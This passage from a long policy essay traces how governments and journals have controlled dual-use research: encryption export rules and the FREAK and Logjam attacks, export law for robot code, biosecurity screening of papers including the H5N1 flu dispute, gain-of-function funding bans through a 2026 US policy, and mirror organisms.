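The Sixth Circuit sided with Junger on the point about speech but did not strike down the export rules. It said that the function code performs matters when a court decides how much regulation to allow, and that the government would have to show that its restriction served a substantial interest and went no further than necessary. It then sent the case back for the lower court to reconsider under the relaxed rules. Neither case left a binding decision on whether a government may require a licence for publishing code. The cases also did not concern model weights, which are harder to call speech because nobody writes or reads them to convey an idea.

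### The weak codes that stayed behind

On 14 January 2000, the government relaxed its rules to let companies export retail encryption of any strength to most of the world after a single government review. Anyone could post encryption source code online if they sent the government a copy or its web address. Exports to embargoed countries were still banned.

During the 1990s American companies had dealt with the old limits by building deliberately weak "export-grade" encryption into products for foreign customers. Web servers had to support both strong and weak encryption to work with browsers everywhere. After 2000 nobody needed the weak grade, but much software still contained it.

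In 2015 researchers published two attacks that exploited it. In the first, FREAK, an attacker between a browser and a website altered the browser's opening message to request export-grade encryption. The server replied with a 512-bit RSA key, which faulty browsers accepted although they hadn't asked for it. The attacker could then find the key's two primes in about seven hours, using roughly $100 of rented computing. When the researchers announced the flaw, more than a third of web servers with trusted security certificates would still supply such a key on request. The second attack, Logjam, similarly weakened the key-exchange method that Diffie and Hellman had published in 1976. After a week of preliminary computation, the researchers could break each connection in about a minute. About 7% of the encrypted sites among the million most visited were exposed.

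These attacks affected Americans as well as the foreigners for whom the weak codes were meant. They were the clearest harm from any of the cryptography controls, and they appeared fifteen years after the policy ended. The harm came from requiring a weakness in the product, not from delaying a paper or refusing a licence. A robot controller that is slower or less agile than the best one would not create the same problem. A compulsory remote override might, because every robot would have to contain it and a hijacker could look for it.

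In 1993 the government proposed the Clipper chip, which was something close to an override for telephones. It offered strong encryption but let investigators recover the key. The National Research Council reports that virtually all the written comments opposed it. The government adopted it as a voluntary standard anyway, but few people wanted to buy it.

### What a robotics laboratory may post or send today

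The argument over codes was part of a wider one about scientific secrecy. In 1982 the Defense Department forced the withdrawal of about 100 unclassified papers from a meeting of optical engineers. President Reagan responded to the protests that followed with National Security Decision Directive 189, issued in September 1985. Under the directive, fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible, and the government should classify any federally funded university research it needs to control. But the directive made an exception for existing statutes, including export law, so a laboratory still has to check the export rules.

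Suppose an American university writes a controller for a humanoid robot and posts the source code on a public website. Under section 734.7 of the Commerce Department's export regulations, unclassified software counts as published when it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", and posting it on an open website is enough. The regulations do not cover published software. Two export lawyers pointed out in the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) that the content hardly matters, and that a researcher can free sensitive material from these controls by releasing it to everyone.

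The general rule has exceptions. Some published encryption software remains covered, although since 2021 people who publish source code that uses standard encryption methods have not had to notify anyone. Files that let a machine make a gun also remain covered when someone posts them online ready for use. Since the government made an exception for this kind of runnable file, it could in principle make one for robot code. The 2025 export rule on AI model weights, which the government soon abandoned, did not cover openly published weights.

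The State Department's rules, which cover military items, are stricter. They list eight ways for information to enter the public domain. Fundamental research at an American university qualifies if the university has accepted no limits on publishing it, but putting information on the internet is not enough. In 2016 a federal appeals court refused to suspend this rule for a company that wanted to post gun files, though it did not decide the free-speech question. An ordinary walking controller should not come under the State Department's rules, but code written to make a humanoid aim and fire a rifle might well. Publication does not exempt personal assistance, so a professor who helps a foreign army design an armed robot may need a licence even if all the code is public.

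Now suppose that the university posts nothing and emails the code to a laboratory in Seoul. Sending it abroad is an export, and so is showing the source code to a foreign student on campus, unless the student is a permanent resident or has protected status. The university may still need no licence, for one of three reasons:

- The code is part of a manuscript that the authors intend to publish, and they are sending it to co-authors or reviewers.
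- The code results from fundamental research, the researchers intend to publish it, and they are free to do so. Section 734.8 then excludes it even before it is public. A sponsor may check a draft for patentable ideas or its own trade secrets, but a general veto over publication would end the exclusion.
- The code is subject to the regulations but does not appear on the control list, which is probably true of most walking controllers. The university can then send it to most countries, after checking for embargoes, banned recipients and forbidden military uses.

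The research exclusion does not cover motor software that a robot manufacturer supplied in confidence, because the software was an input to the research rather than a result of it. A laboratory that sends its whole repository to Seoul may be sending that software too.

In a 1980 report to Congress, the Commerce Department justified its leniency toward publications. It judged that published data did little harm to national security because people seldom master a technology just by reading about it, without help from its developers. This argument is good for papers but weaker for software, as Davida told the House committee that year, because microprocessors let people turn almost abstract ideas into machines overnight.

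The exclusions also put laboratories that restrict access at a disadvantage. A laboratory that posts everything publicly is outside the Commerce Department's rules, but if it gives the files only to approved users who promise not to pass them on, the code no longer counts as published. Unless the research exclusion still applies, the laboratory then has to check its code against the control list and check every foreign user who asks for a copy.

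## Biology journals and review boards decide what to publish, 2001 to 2013

Australian scientists wanted to control rodents by turning mousepox, a relative of smallpox that infects mice, into a contraceptive. They added a gene to the virus and found that this made it far deadlier. It killed even vaccinated mice and mice with inherited resistance. They published the result in the *Journal of Virology* early in 2001.

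Critics feared that someone could use the same method to make smallpox deadlier, and some thought the paper showed terrorists how to do it. Other scientists valued it as a warning and as a contribution to the study of infectious disease. The paper was also less surprising than the reaction suggested. According to Rappert (2014), in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, the Australians argued that earlier work by others and their own later work also indicated how to make viruses more lethal, but those papers received little attention.

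Staff at the National Security Agency could read a new cryptography paper and tell whether it mattered. No agency did this for biology, so the job fell to journal editors, most of whom had never thought about weapons. In September and October 2001, someone mailed anthrax to members of Congress and the media.

### The editors' statement and the Fink report

Some authors soon began asking journals to let them leave crucial details out of their papers. Defrancesco reported in *Bioterrorism papers under scrutiny* that Ronald Atlas, president of the American Society for Microbiology (ASM), responded in July 2002 by asking the National Academy of Sciences to call publishers together. In February 2003 a group of 32 editors, mostly from American journals, issued a joint statement. They accepted that an editor might sometimes conclude that "the potential harm of publication outweighs the potential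 societal benefits", and should then have the paper changed or reject it.

The editors also promised to print enough detail for other scientists to repeat the work. In a talk summarised in NSABB's *Sustaining Progress in the Life Sciences* (2009), Linda Miller, an editor at *Nature*, later explained that this meant editors would not cut methods to make a paper more acceptable if the cut stopped others from checking it. This left very little room for redaction, because most of the details needed to repeat an experiment would also be useful to someone who wanted to misuse it.

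The editors said that they could not capture dangerous information in a list. A National Research Council committee under the geneticist Gerald Fink tried anyway. Its report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), usually known as the Fink report, named seven classes of "experiments of concern". They are experiments that would:

- show how to make a vaccine ineffective;
- make a microbe resistant to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs;
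- make a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe virulent;
- make a pathogen spread more easily;
- change the range of species that a pathogen infects;
- help a pathogen escape diagnosis or detection;
- turn a biological agent or toxin into a weapon.

The mousepox experiment fits the first and third classes. Fink's committee wanted the biosafety committees that already oversaw recombinant DNA work to review such experiments before they began. It reasoned that by the time a scientist submits a manuscript, colleagues and conference audiences have often heard much of its content. The committee left decisions about publication to scientists and editors.

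The committee's proposals also led the government to set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which first met in the summer of 2005 and could only advise. That autumn it considered two papers on the 1918 influenza virus, which had killed 40 to 50 million people and which scientists had now reconstructed. The board supported publication but wanted the papers to include more about the benefits to public health. According to the National Academies, *Science* printed the reconstruction paper without those changes. The journal's editor wrote that officials could not suppress an unclassified paper merely by calling it sensitive.

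In another case that year, a senior health official objected to a mathematical model of an attack on the milk supply only after *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) had accepted the paper and sent proofs to reporters. The journal delayed the paper, met officials to hear their concerns, and then published it unchanged.

### What the journals caught

*Biorisk Management Case Study* (Gordon, Casini and colleagues, 2023) describes several filters that ASM's journals use. Software searches each manuscript for worrying words, such as the names of listed pathogens, and people check it against a set of questions. Anything they flag goes to the editor-in-chief, and sometimes to a committee that includes current and former members of the biosecurity board. Other journals rely more on referees or ask authors to flag risky work themselves.

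The published figures are patchy, but they point the same way.

| Journals | Received | Flagged | Altered | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASM journals, sample taken after the 2003 statement | 16,000 | 3 | None redacted | 0 |
| *Nature* journals, about 2005 to 2008 | 74,000 in biology | 28 | No figure | 0 |
| *Science* and PNAS, 2003 to 2008 | No figure | One or two a year | No figure | 0 |
| *Biosecurity and Bioterrorism*, first six years | No figure | 3 | 1 | 2 |
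| *Nature*, 2015 and 2016 | No figure | 6 | No figure | 0 |

That is about one paper in 5,300 for the ASM sample and one in 2,600 for the *Nature* journals. The only refusals came from a small policy journal, whose editor described them at a 2008 meeting. One of the refused papers explained how to defeat tests for smallpox. Its author offered to leave out the sensitive part and have readers request it from a third party. The journal declined, and another journal published the paper, so even a firm refusal may only delay publication.

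These figures are good evidence that screening did not lead to the wave of censorship many scientists had feared. They don't reliably show that dangerous papers were rare, because screeners who can't recognise such papers will also report very few. Harris (2016), in evidence to a National Academies committee, cited a 2011 survey of 127 editors in which only 11 had any experience of biosecurity review. *One Study, Two Paths* (2012) describes another survey, in which one editor had handled dual-use manuscripts without ever having heard the term.

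Rappert adds that the reviews made it hard to object to any paper. Reviewers had to show that a single paper added a new danger, although most papers add only a little to earlier ones. They also had to guess who might misuse the paper and how, while everyone took its benefits more or less for granted.

Some scientists may have avoided or withheld risky research before any editor could review it. In a 2007 survey of American scientists, nearly one in six said that worries about bioterrorism had led them to change what they studied, whom they worked with or what they told others. Only 16% of the people approached completed the survey, and those who worried most may have been the most likely to answer, so the true share could be much lower. Having security specialists reread a random sample of unflagged papers would be a better check on the journals.

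Reviewers at the proposal stage also flagged very little. One British research council flagged fewer than a dozen of more than 10,000 applications. But three cases at Duke University suggest that a plan is easier to change than a finished experiment. In 2005 a researcher there proposed altering the mousepox virus to test a treatment, and withdrew the application after federal reviewers raised the risk of misuse. In 2007 another researcher replaced a toxin gene with a harmless marker after questions from the university's biosafety committee. The committee cleared the third project, which went ahead. The committee's reviews took two to six weeks. Its co-chair, Richard Frothingham, admitted that nobody knew whether the reviews had prevented any harm.

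### The bird flu papers

H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the several hundred people known to have caught it, but it very rarely spread between people. By 2011 two teams had produced altered forms that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam sent his paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison sent his to *Nature*. The US government had funded both teams' work.

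The biosecurity board received the two manuscripts in November 2011. It advised the journals to publish the conclusions but to leave out the methods and the list of mutations, so that readers could not repeat the work. It also wanted the authors to explain the benefits of the research and their safety precautions. The board reviewed six manuscripts between 2005 and 2012 and advised withholding results from only these two.

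In January 2012 about 40 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in this kind of experiment. It lasted about a year. Like the biologists of 1974, they suspended their own work, but this time the disputed results already existed. The pause gave governments time to debate future experiments but did not settle what should happen to the two papers.

In February, the World Health Organization (WHO) called a meeting where participants heard details that were not yet public. They favoured publishing both papers in full, once there was a plan for explaining them to the public. Their reasons were diplomatic as well as scientific. In 2011, after years of argument, countries had agreed to share samples of flu viruses that might cause a pandemic. According to Harris, both the WHO and the American board worried that countries might stop sharing samples if they could not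 see the research.

The board met again at the end of March to consider revised manuscripts. It voted unanimously in favour of publishing Kawaoka's in full, and 12 to 6 in favour of publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some further changes to the text. The majority said new information had made immediate misuse look less likely and the benefits to public health look greater.

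One member of the board was not persuaded and complained, in a letter leaked to the press, that the discussion had been less about weighing risks than about "how to get us out of this difficult situation". The board had no agreed method for weighing risks. Its 2007 guidelines set out who should review a project and when, but not how to compare the benefit of a possible vaccine with the risk of a possible attack.

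The Dutch government would not let Fouchier send his revised paper to *Science* without an export licence. He applied for one under protest and received it in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

The licence was the only legally binding control on publication in this case, since the American board could only advise. It came very late, as the journal had received an earlier version of the paper the previous year. American rules would have treated the same email differently, because they exempt a manuscript on its way to open publication. Erasmus challenged the licence requirement in court. A district court sided with the government in 2013, and an appeal court annulled that ruling in 2015 without deciding whether Fouchier had needed a licence.

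Harris sees a useful precedent here, at least for the rare paper with dangerous details. A licensing office can approve a request as well as refuse it, and someone has the legal duty to decide who may receive the information. That is a fair point, but a licence to send a paper to a journal that will publish it in effect lets everyone have the information. Licensing makes more sense when the details are going to a few named laboratories.

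### Too late to withhold, and nobody to hold the details

The bird flu experiments clearly fell into at least two of the Fink report's seven classes, those on how easily a pathogen spreads and which species it infects. A committee using the report could have identified them from the grant proposals. In 2007 the biosecurity board had proposed that scientists identify such projects and their institutions review them, but by late 2011 the government had not formally responded. So the first serious argument about publication took place after the experiments were over. By then the co-authors, editors and referees had the details, and Fouchier had described his results at a conference in Malta that September.

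Health laboratories that tracked bird flu would have needed the details that the board's first recommendation would have removed, but no system existed for giving those details only to them. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation for Dual-Use and Gain-of-Function* (2018) explains that Reagan's 1985 directive left nothing between open publication and classification. Classifying the work after it was done was hardly practical, because ordinary university laboratories had done it. Redaction could also have ended the research's exemption from American export rules. At the March meeting, the board urged the government to set up a system of controlled access quickly.

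Virologists who wanted full publication argued that health officials needed to know the mutations to recognise a dangerous strain in samples from birds, and that other laboratories needed the methods to check the results and to test vaccines and drugs. *Nature*'s editors sided with them in 2012, deciding that the journal would not redact key findings or send them only to chosen readers. Its editor-in-chief, Philip Campbell, later gave the National Academies mostly practical reasons. Somebody would have to hold the data, decide who qualified to see them, and keep them confidential once they had reached a university or a public health laboratory. He also feared that delays and uncertainty about credit would put young scientists off the field.

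Most of Campbell's objections are to the lack of a system, and governments can build one. Harris points out that the United States, Britain, Canada, Denmark and Israel already had procedures for vetting researchers who wanted to handle dangerous pathogens. Governments could have built on those procedures to vet people who wanted to read about the pathogens. It would have been much harder to build a system in the few months the journals were prepared to wait.

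Michael Imperiale, a virologist, and David Relman, a microbiologist, who had both served on the board, later argued for a middle course. Imperiale suggested slowing access for a while as an alternative to releasing everything at once. This answers the common complaint that knowledge always gets out in the end. Rappert also questions that complaint, arguing much as the Commerce Department did in 1980 that a paper does not pass on practical skills. If skills matter that much, withholding a list of mutations may create a useful delay, but publishing it also gives an amateur less help than the critics feared.

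In early 2012, when the choice was between publishing everything and keeping the details from people who tracked the disease, the virologists had the stronger argument. Their case for having done the experiments at all was more open to question, and critics challenged the usefulness of the work in unusual detail. Many scientists and security experts objected mainly because they thought the experiments were unsafe. Redacting a paper does not stop a virus from escaping the laboratory that made it, and the federal funding pause of 2014 applied to experiments rather than papers.

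### A redaction that the authors wanted

In 2013 researchers at California's health department reported what appeared to be a new type of botulinum toxin, one of the most poisonous substances known. No existing antitoxin seemed to work against it. The researchers consulted several federal agencies and decided to withhold the genetic sequence until a treatment existed. The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* waived its rule that authors must release such data and published two papers without the sequence. Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Redaction of sensitive data in the publication of dual use research* that they knew of no earlier life-science paper redacted for security reasons.

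The redaction went more smoothly than the bird flu dispute because the authors proposed it themselves before publication, it covered only one piece of data, and it had a stated end point, which the board's 2011 advice had lacked. Researchers later found that existing antitoxins blocked the toxin, so the danger was smaller than the authors had thought. Their caution was reasonable given what they knew at the time, but withholding the sequence also made it harder for outsiders to discover the mistake.

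### Preprints

All of these controls depended on an editor seeing the paper before the public did. Biologists began to lose that safeguard in November 2013, when the server bioRxiv started posting preprints, which are papers that have not yet been peer reviewed. Its medical counterpart, medRxiv, followed in 2019.

Both servers screen every submission before posting it. According to *The Story behind the Science* (2026), a history of the two servers, they have a "do no harm" policy and turn down papers that might jeopardise public health measures. During the covid pandemic they refused papers that proposed treatments based only on computer predictions, at a time when staff worried about runs on ordinary medicines. This is sensible, but a quick check for quality will tend to let through strong science with dangerous consequences, which is what a biosecurity screener has to catch. There seem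 to be no public counts of how many preprints either server has flagged or refused on biosecurity grounds, so outsiders can't compare them with the journals.

Screening is less thorough at preprint servers. *Biosecurity in an age of open science* (2022) cites an analysis in which 68% of preprint servers did some kind of check before posting. At a National Academies meeting in 2016, Inder Verma, the editor of PNAS, asked what a journal should do when a submitted paper is already on a server. The journal can still reject the paper, but its contents are already public.

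Ethics reviewers at AI conferences, who began work in 2020, face the same problem, because they often receive papers that anyone can already download.

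## Funding pauses and bans in biology, 2014 to 2026

After the dispute over the bird flu papers, the US government shifted its scrutiny from manuscripts to grant proposals, which it could judge before anyone did the experiments. Over the next twelve years it tried a funding pause, then case-by-case review, and finally a ban.

### The pause of 2014

In 2014 two government laboratories had accidents, one with anthrax and one with bird flu. On 17 October the White House announced that federal agencies would stop funding certain gain-of-function experiments while advisers weighed the risks and benefits.

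NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) set out narrow terms for the pause. It covered only projects that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading between them through the respiratory tract. Researchers could still study natural strains. The head of an agency could exempt work that was urgently necessary for public health or national security. The government also encouraged scientists who were already funded to pause such work voluntarily.

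Francis Collins, then director of the NIH, later said that the pause had stopped 21 projects, ten of which had received exemptions, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. By his count, nearly half of the projects resumed before the pause ended. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) instead counts 18 letters to 14 institutions, perhaps because one letter could cover several projects.

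Some researchers found safer substitutes during the pause. Kawaoka, one of the two bird flu researchers, told CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, that his team had been using a test system without live virus to look for changes that help the virus's copying machinery work in mammals (news article, *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*). Once the pause was over, he planned to propose trying those changes in the virus itself. The pause changed his research, but it only postponed the riskier experiment.

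People disagreed about which experiments the pause covered, because the rule depended on what researchers expected an experiment to do. The EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit, had NIH funding for a study at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. Researchers there gave a bat coronavirus the spike proteins of eight others (a virus uses its spikes to attach to cells) and found that the modified virus could infect human cells. Critics have argued that the pause should have applied. Others reply that the original virus could already infect human cells, so the experiment did not enhance it. The NIH reportedly agreed with the second group. The argument became far more bitter after the covid pandemic, whose origin is still disputed.

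### Case by case, 2017 to 2025

The pause ended on 19 December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the NIH's parent department, adopted a review process. According to NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017), the process applied to any pathogen, not just the three kinds of virus covered by the pause. A project needed review if it was "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. This was defined as a microbe that someone had made more transmissible or more virulent, and that was likely to spread uncontrollably among people and cause serious illness or death.

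Reviewers judged proposals by eight criteria, including that the science was sound, that the laboratory could do the work safely, and that there was no equally effective but less risky way to answer the question. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch saw a loophole in that last criterion. If the question is whether one particular strain can easily evolve to spread between ferrets, only the dangerous experiment can answer it with certainty, so the proposal will always meet the criterion. He also doubted that the answer was worth much, because every natural strain is different.

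Very few projects went through this process. The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says* reports that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had found only three by January 2023. *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*, a page from ASPR, the department's preparedness office, lists four. Two of those four had passed peer review in 2013 and were then covered by the pause.

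Perhaps hardly anyone proposed such work. But the GAO also found that funding agencies could interpret "reasonably anticipated" subjectively and inconsistently, so HHS could not be sure it was seeing every project it should, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS oversight of pathogen research is lacking, report finds*. Outsiders could not tell how many projects had been proposed either, because HHS did not publish its assessments or say how many projects applicants had withdrawn. In *High Risk Research* (2026), the GAO still criticized HHS for not consistently disclosing how it weighed risks or how many projects involved these pathogens. The journals' low counts could likewise reflect missed cases.

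In May 2024 the Biden administration announced a replacement that combined this review with older rules on dual-use biology. According to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), it would have covered more experiments, though fewer than an earlier proposal. The policy had two categories of research. The first covered worrying types of experiments on certain agents, including every agent on the government's list of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and required oversight from the researcher's institution and the funding agency. The second covered work that might produce an enhanced pandemic pathogen, which also needed review by the agency's parent department.

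That policy was due to take effect in May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed an executive order to end federal support for "dangerous" gain-of-function research and write new rules. The NIH carried out the first part in June through *Implementation Update* (2025). The agency would terminate support for such research by foreign entities in "countries of concern" or countries with inadequate oversight, and suspend support for the rest at least until the new rules were in place. As quoted by the University of Maine, the notice defined dangerous research as enhancing a disease-causing agent's "pathogenicity or increasing its transmissibility", which, taken literally, includes small changes to mild germs.

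### The policy of July 2026

The new rules, which the United States Government dated 20 July 2026 and released eight days later, replaced all the earlier ones. They forbid federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes:

- making a biological agent more harmful;
- disrupting useful immunity to it or the effectiveness of a vaccine;
- making it resistant to useful treatments or preventive drugs, or harder to detect;
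- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disperse;
- changing which species or tissues it can infect;
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
- creating or reconstructing an eradicated or extinct agent.

The ban applies only if the research could also have "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge in hospital admissions or heavy losses in farm trade.

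Most of the list comes from the 2004 Fink report, but it omits the report's class on weaponisation and adds the last two outcomes. The Fink committee wanted biosafety panels to review such experiments, whereas the new policy denies them funding. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson (2026) counts the 2011 bird flu experiments and the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus among the work the policy prohibits. He is a virologist who writes for Biosafety Now, a group that campaigns against such research.

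"Potential" dangerous research, which "could potentially result in" one of the seven outcomes, can still receive funding after review. The distinction is therefore between a substantial risk of an outcome and a mere possibility. Under the definitions, an outcome counts as a potential one if experts would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood", and not if it is technically possible but highly unlikely. The definitions do not specify how likely an outcome must be for the risk to be substantial.

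The wording adds to the confusion. One table permits potential dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research after review, but every such project needs a risk plan, and the definition of that plan excludes plans for allowing "DGOF or potential DGOF research". The most likely reading is that researchers must redesign the experiment until reviewers are satisfied that it will not become dangerous.

Before applying, the lead investigator decides whether the project falls into either category and attests to the answer in writing. A designated official at the institution certifies the application. If the answer is "perhaps", the investigator analyses the risks and benefits with an institutional panel of at least five qualified people who have no stake in the project. If an agency then wants to fund the work, the investigator and the panel prepare a full assessment and the risk plan.

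These go to an independent, government-wide body that includes specialists in biology, law enforcement and national security. It should advise the agency within 90 days where practicable, or within 30 when a declared emergency or national security makes the work urgent. Once the work is funded, the institutional panel checks at least once a year that researchers are following the plan. An investigator whose experiment turns out to be dangerous must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours.

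A system like this is most likely to miss investigators who wrongly answer "no", through carelessness or to avoid the paperwork. The independent body may therefore audit a random sample of up to 25% of negative attestations each year. Journals had no comparable check on papers that nobody flagged. But the audits are optional, so the body could comply without auditing any. Because everyone who applies for federal life-science money has to attest, auditing even a small percentage would require one panel to read a large number of attestations.

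A researcher or institution that breaks the rules can lose current funding and become ineligible for more for up to five years. Recipients must also confirm that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay them. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) notes that this wording may expose them to claims under the False Claims Act, the main law against defrauding the government.

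These restrictions all depend on federal funding. A university that takes federal money must also look for dangerous projects in its privately funded work and report them every year, but the policy only encourages it to stop them. A company without federal funding has no duties under the policy, though ignoring it may hurt the company's chances of a later grant or contract. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that the private sector does about a quarter of American research on human pathogens. According to a footnote in the policy, a complete ban would need legislation.

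Stricter review by journals remains voluntary, but grant conditions can affect publication. A risk plan that the researcher must accept to receive funding may require them to alert publishers before submitting a manuscript, or to limit what the team shares. A laboratory that accepts limits on sharing can also lose the exclusion from export controls for fundamental research.

### What had appeared by December

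Researchers can't use the new procedure until the agencies explain it. The policy gives them 180 days to do so in one section and 120 in another. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) adopts the 120-day deadline, which passed on 17 November, and a 90-day deadline, which passed on 18 October, for setting up the independent body. The projects that the NIH has already flagged stay suspended until the explanation and the independent body both exist.

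The 24 November version of Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes, included NIH notices as recent as 16 November but no NIH guidance on this policy. It described the flagged projects as still paused, about seventeen months after the NIH suspended them. The policy also required the director of national intelligence and three departments to publish a list of foreign entities of concern by 17 November. The Harvard page doesn't mention that list, but it mostly covers the NIH, so the omission is weak evidence that the list was late.

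In August the NIH also published a draft that would replace its guidelines on recombinant DNA, which go back to 1976, and extend its oversight to a broader range of biohazards. It was still considering public comments in November.

### Too vague, too strict, or too easy to escape

NIH director Jay Bhattacharya made the official case in the Wall Street Journal. According to Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*, he argued that some research is too risky to pursue, that all of biomedicine must watch for risks, and that researchers, institutions and funders should be accountable for how they report them. He ended with the example of Enrico Fermi, who by Bhattacharya's account started the first nuclear reactor in 1942 only after calculating that it had no chance of blowing up Chicago.

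The comparison with Fermi's reactor is a problem for the policy because Fermi had a theory from which to calculate what his reactor would do, and nobody can make a similar calculation for an altered virus. This is partly because no single American database collects reports of laboratory accidents. A standard of zero risk would rule out most work with live pathogens, and any looser standard requires someone to decide how much risk is acceptable.

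The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) called the line between dangerous and potentially dangerous research ambiguous. Wain-Hobson dismisses this because biologists have known most of the seven categories since 2004, but he doesn't address the threshold of likelihood. *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) reports that even Lipsitch, who has campaigned for tighter control for years, thinks the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive". The ambiguity matters much more now than when the worst consequence of crossing the threshold was a committee meeting. A scientist who could lose five years of funding has good reason to avoid harmless experiments that look a bit like forbidden ones. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, suspects that the government wants to deter scientists in this way.

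The ASM also fears that the country will be less ready for the next outbreak. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should invest in safe facilities and training rather than prohibit research. Supporters say the experiments help health officials spot dangerous strains and decide which vaccines to stockpile. But Lipsitch said in 2017 that such work had "done almost nothing to improve our preparedness", Scientific American reported.

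The policy permits the development of essential medical products, and according to a footnote, reviewers should weigh that benefit against the harm. This protects a company testing a vaccine better than it protects a virologist whose results might lead to one in ten years. The critics' case is stronger for research like the virologist's, but the benefits of that research are also the hardest to demonstrate.

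The Congressional Research Service warned in 2025 that researchers might also move abroad or into private companies. The policy partly addresses moves abroad because it covers American money spent in other countries, including grants like Fouchier's, but it can't stop another government from funding the work. Officials have asked other countries to join the effort and have set up a working group to consider rules for private research.

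### Designs on a computer

Under the policy, scientists may use a federal grant to write software that designs new biological agents and to design agents with it. The restrictions apply when a proposal includes plans to make a dangerous organism that came out of such work. But the policy prohibits computational research that involves a foreign entity of concern, even if nobody plans to make anything. An interagency group will monitor AI in biology.

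There is a reasonable argument for drawing the line there. A file can't infect anyone or contaminate anything that leaves a laboratory. Making a virus from it requires obtaining the genetic material, assembling it and growing the result, and each step takes skill and offers a chance to intervene. The government is tightening controls on the first step. Under guidance that the NIH issued on 13 November 2026, the researchers it funds will have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that follow a national screening policy, starting in July 2027. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening of online DNA orders mandatory, because AI may erode the knowledge barriers that have kept biological weapons out of reach.

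The line works less well against deliberate misuse, because anyone who gets hold of a design can try to make it. The policy lists "information hazard", meaning harm from knowledge itself, among the consequences that can make research dangerous, but it does not restrict purely computational work. Some developers of AI models for biology use gated access to fill part of this gap.

A robotics funder that copied the rule would pay for any controller that researchers trained in a simulator, and would review a project only when they planned to run a dangerous controller on a real robot. In virology, the physical experiment is difficult and is where an accident could start an epidemic. Putting a controller on a humanoid is often much easier, especially with a ready-made package like *Booster Gym*. The rule would also cover laboratory tests but not the release of the finished controller, which is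 the larger danger.

Testing on real robots still matters, because a team that skips it will tend to release a less reliable controller. But anyone who owns the same robot can finish developing the controller. A funder who wanted to follow the biology rule's reasoning, rather than its wording, would look for the step that makes a design usable and is still hard to take. For a skill such as handling a rifle, that step might be releasing a tested controller or buying a robot strong and steady enough for the task.

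The exception for entities of concern could have a larger effect in robotics than the rule itself. Both makes of humanoid in Zhang and colleagues' tests come from Chinese companies. If a robotics policy listed those companies and treated work with their software as involving them, it would restrict who took part in the research without limiting what the controller could do. An American laboratory could lose funding for simulating a Chinese robot while a neighbour trained an American one to do the same things.

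### Mirror organisms

Many molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of gloves. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA with right-handed sugars. A mirror organism, which nobody has made, would use the opposite forms throughout.

In December 2024, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota and 37 other scientists asked in the journal *Science* that nobody create mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary bacteria. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shapes of their molecules, so mirror bacteria might evade the defences of people, animals and plants. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also be unable to attack them. The group thought such bacteria were at least ten years away. It wanted funders to reject any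 project that aimed to create them, but to continue allowing work on individual mirror-image molecules, which could make longer-lasting drugs. Adamala had given up her own work towards a mirror cell.

A footnote in the 2026 policy counts the creation of mirror organisms as making a biological agent more harmful, which puts it under the funding ban. Wain-Hobson calls this excellent, and for American federal money it is what the 2024 group asked of funders. But the policy does not define a mirror organism or specify how close to one a laboratory may come. A team that wants to build a mirror-image ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, would have to guess whether its work counts as potentially dangerous. Designing a mirror genome on a computer remains eligible for funding.

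This ban blocks much less useful work than the one on altered viruses. No company sells a product that depends on mirror bacteria, and no health agency needs them to track a disease. As in 1974, some of the scientists who called for the ban might otherwise have done the work. The NIH could relax its recombinant DNA rules as researchers gained experience, but the evidence on mirror organisms will have to come indirectly, from studies of how immune systems and enzymes respond to mirror-image molecules, because the most direct test would require making the organism.

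## Calls to halt whole lines of machine research, 2013 to 2026

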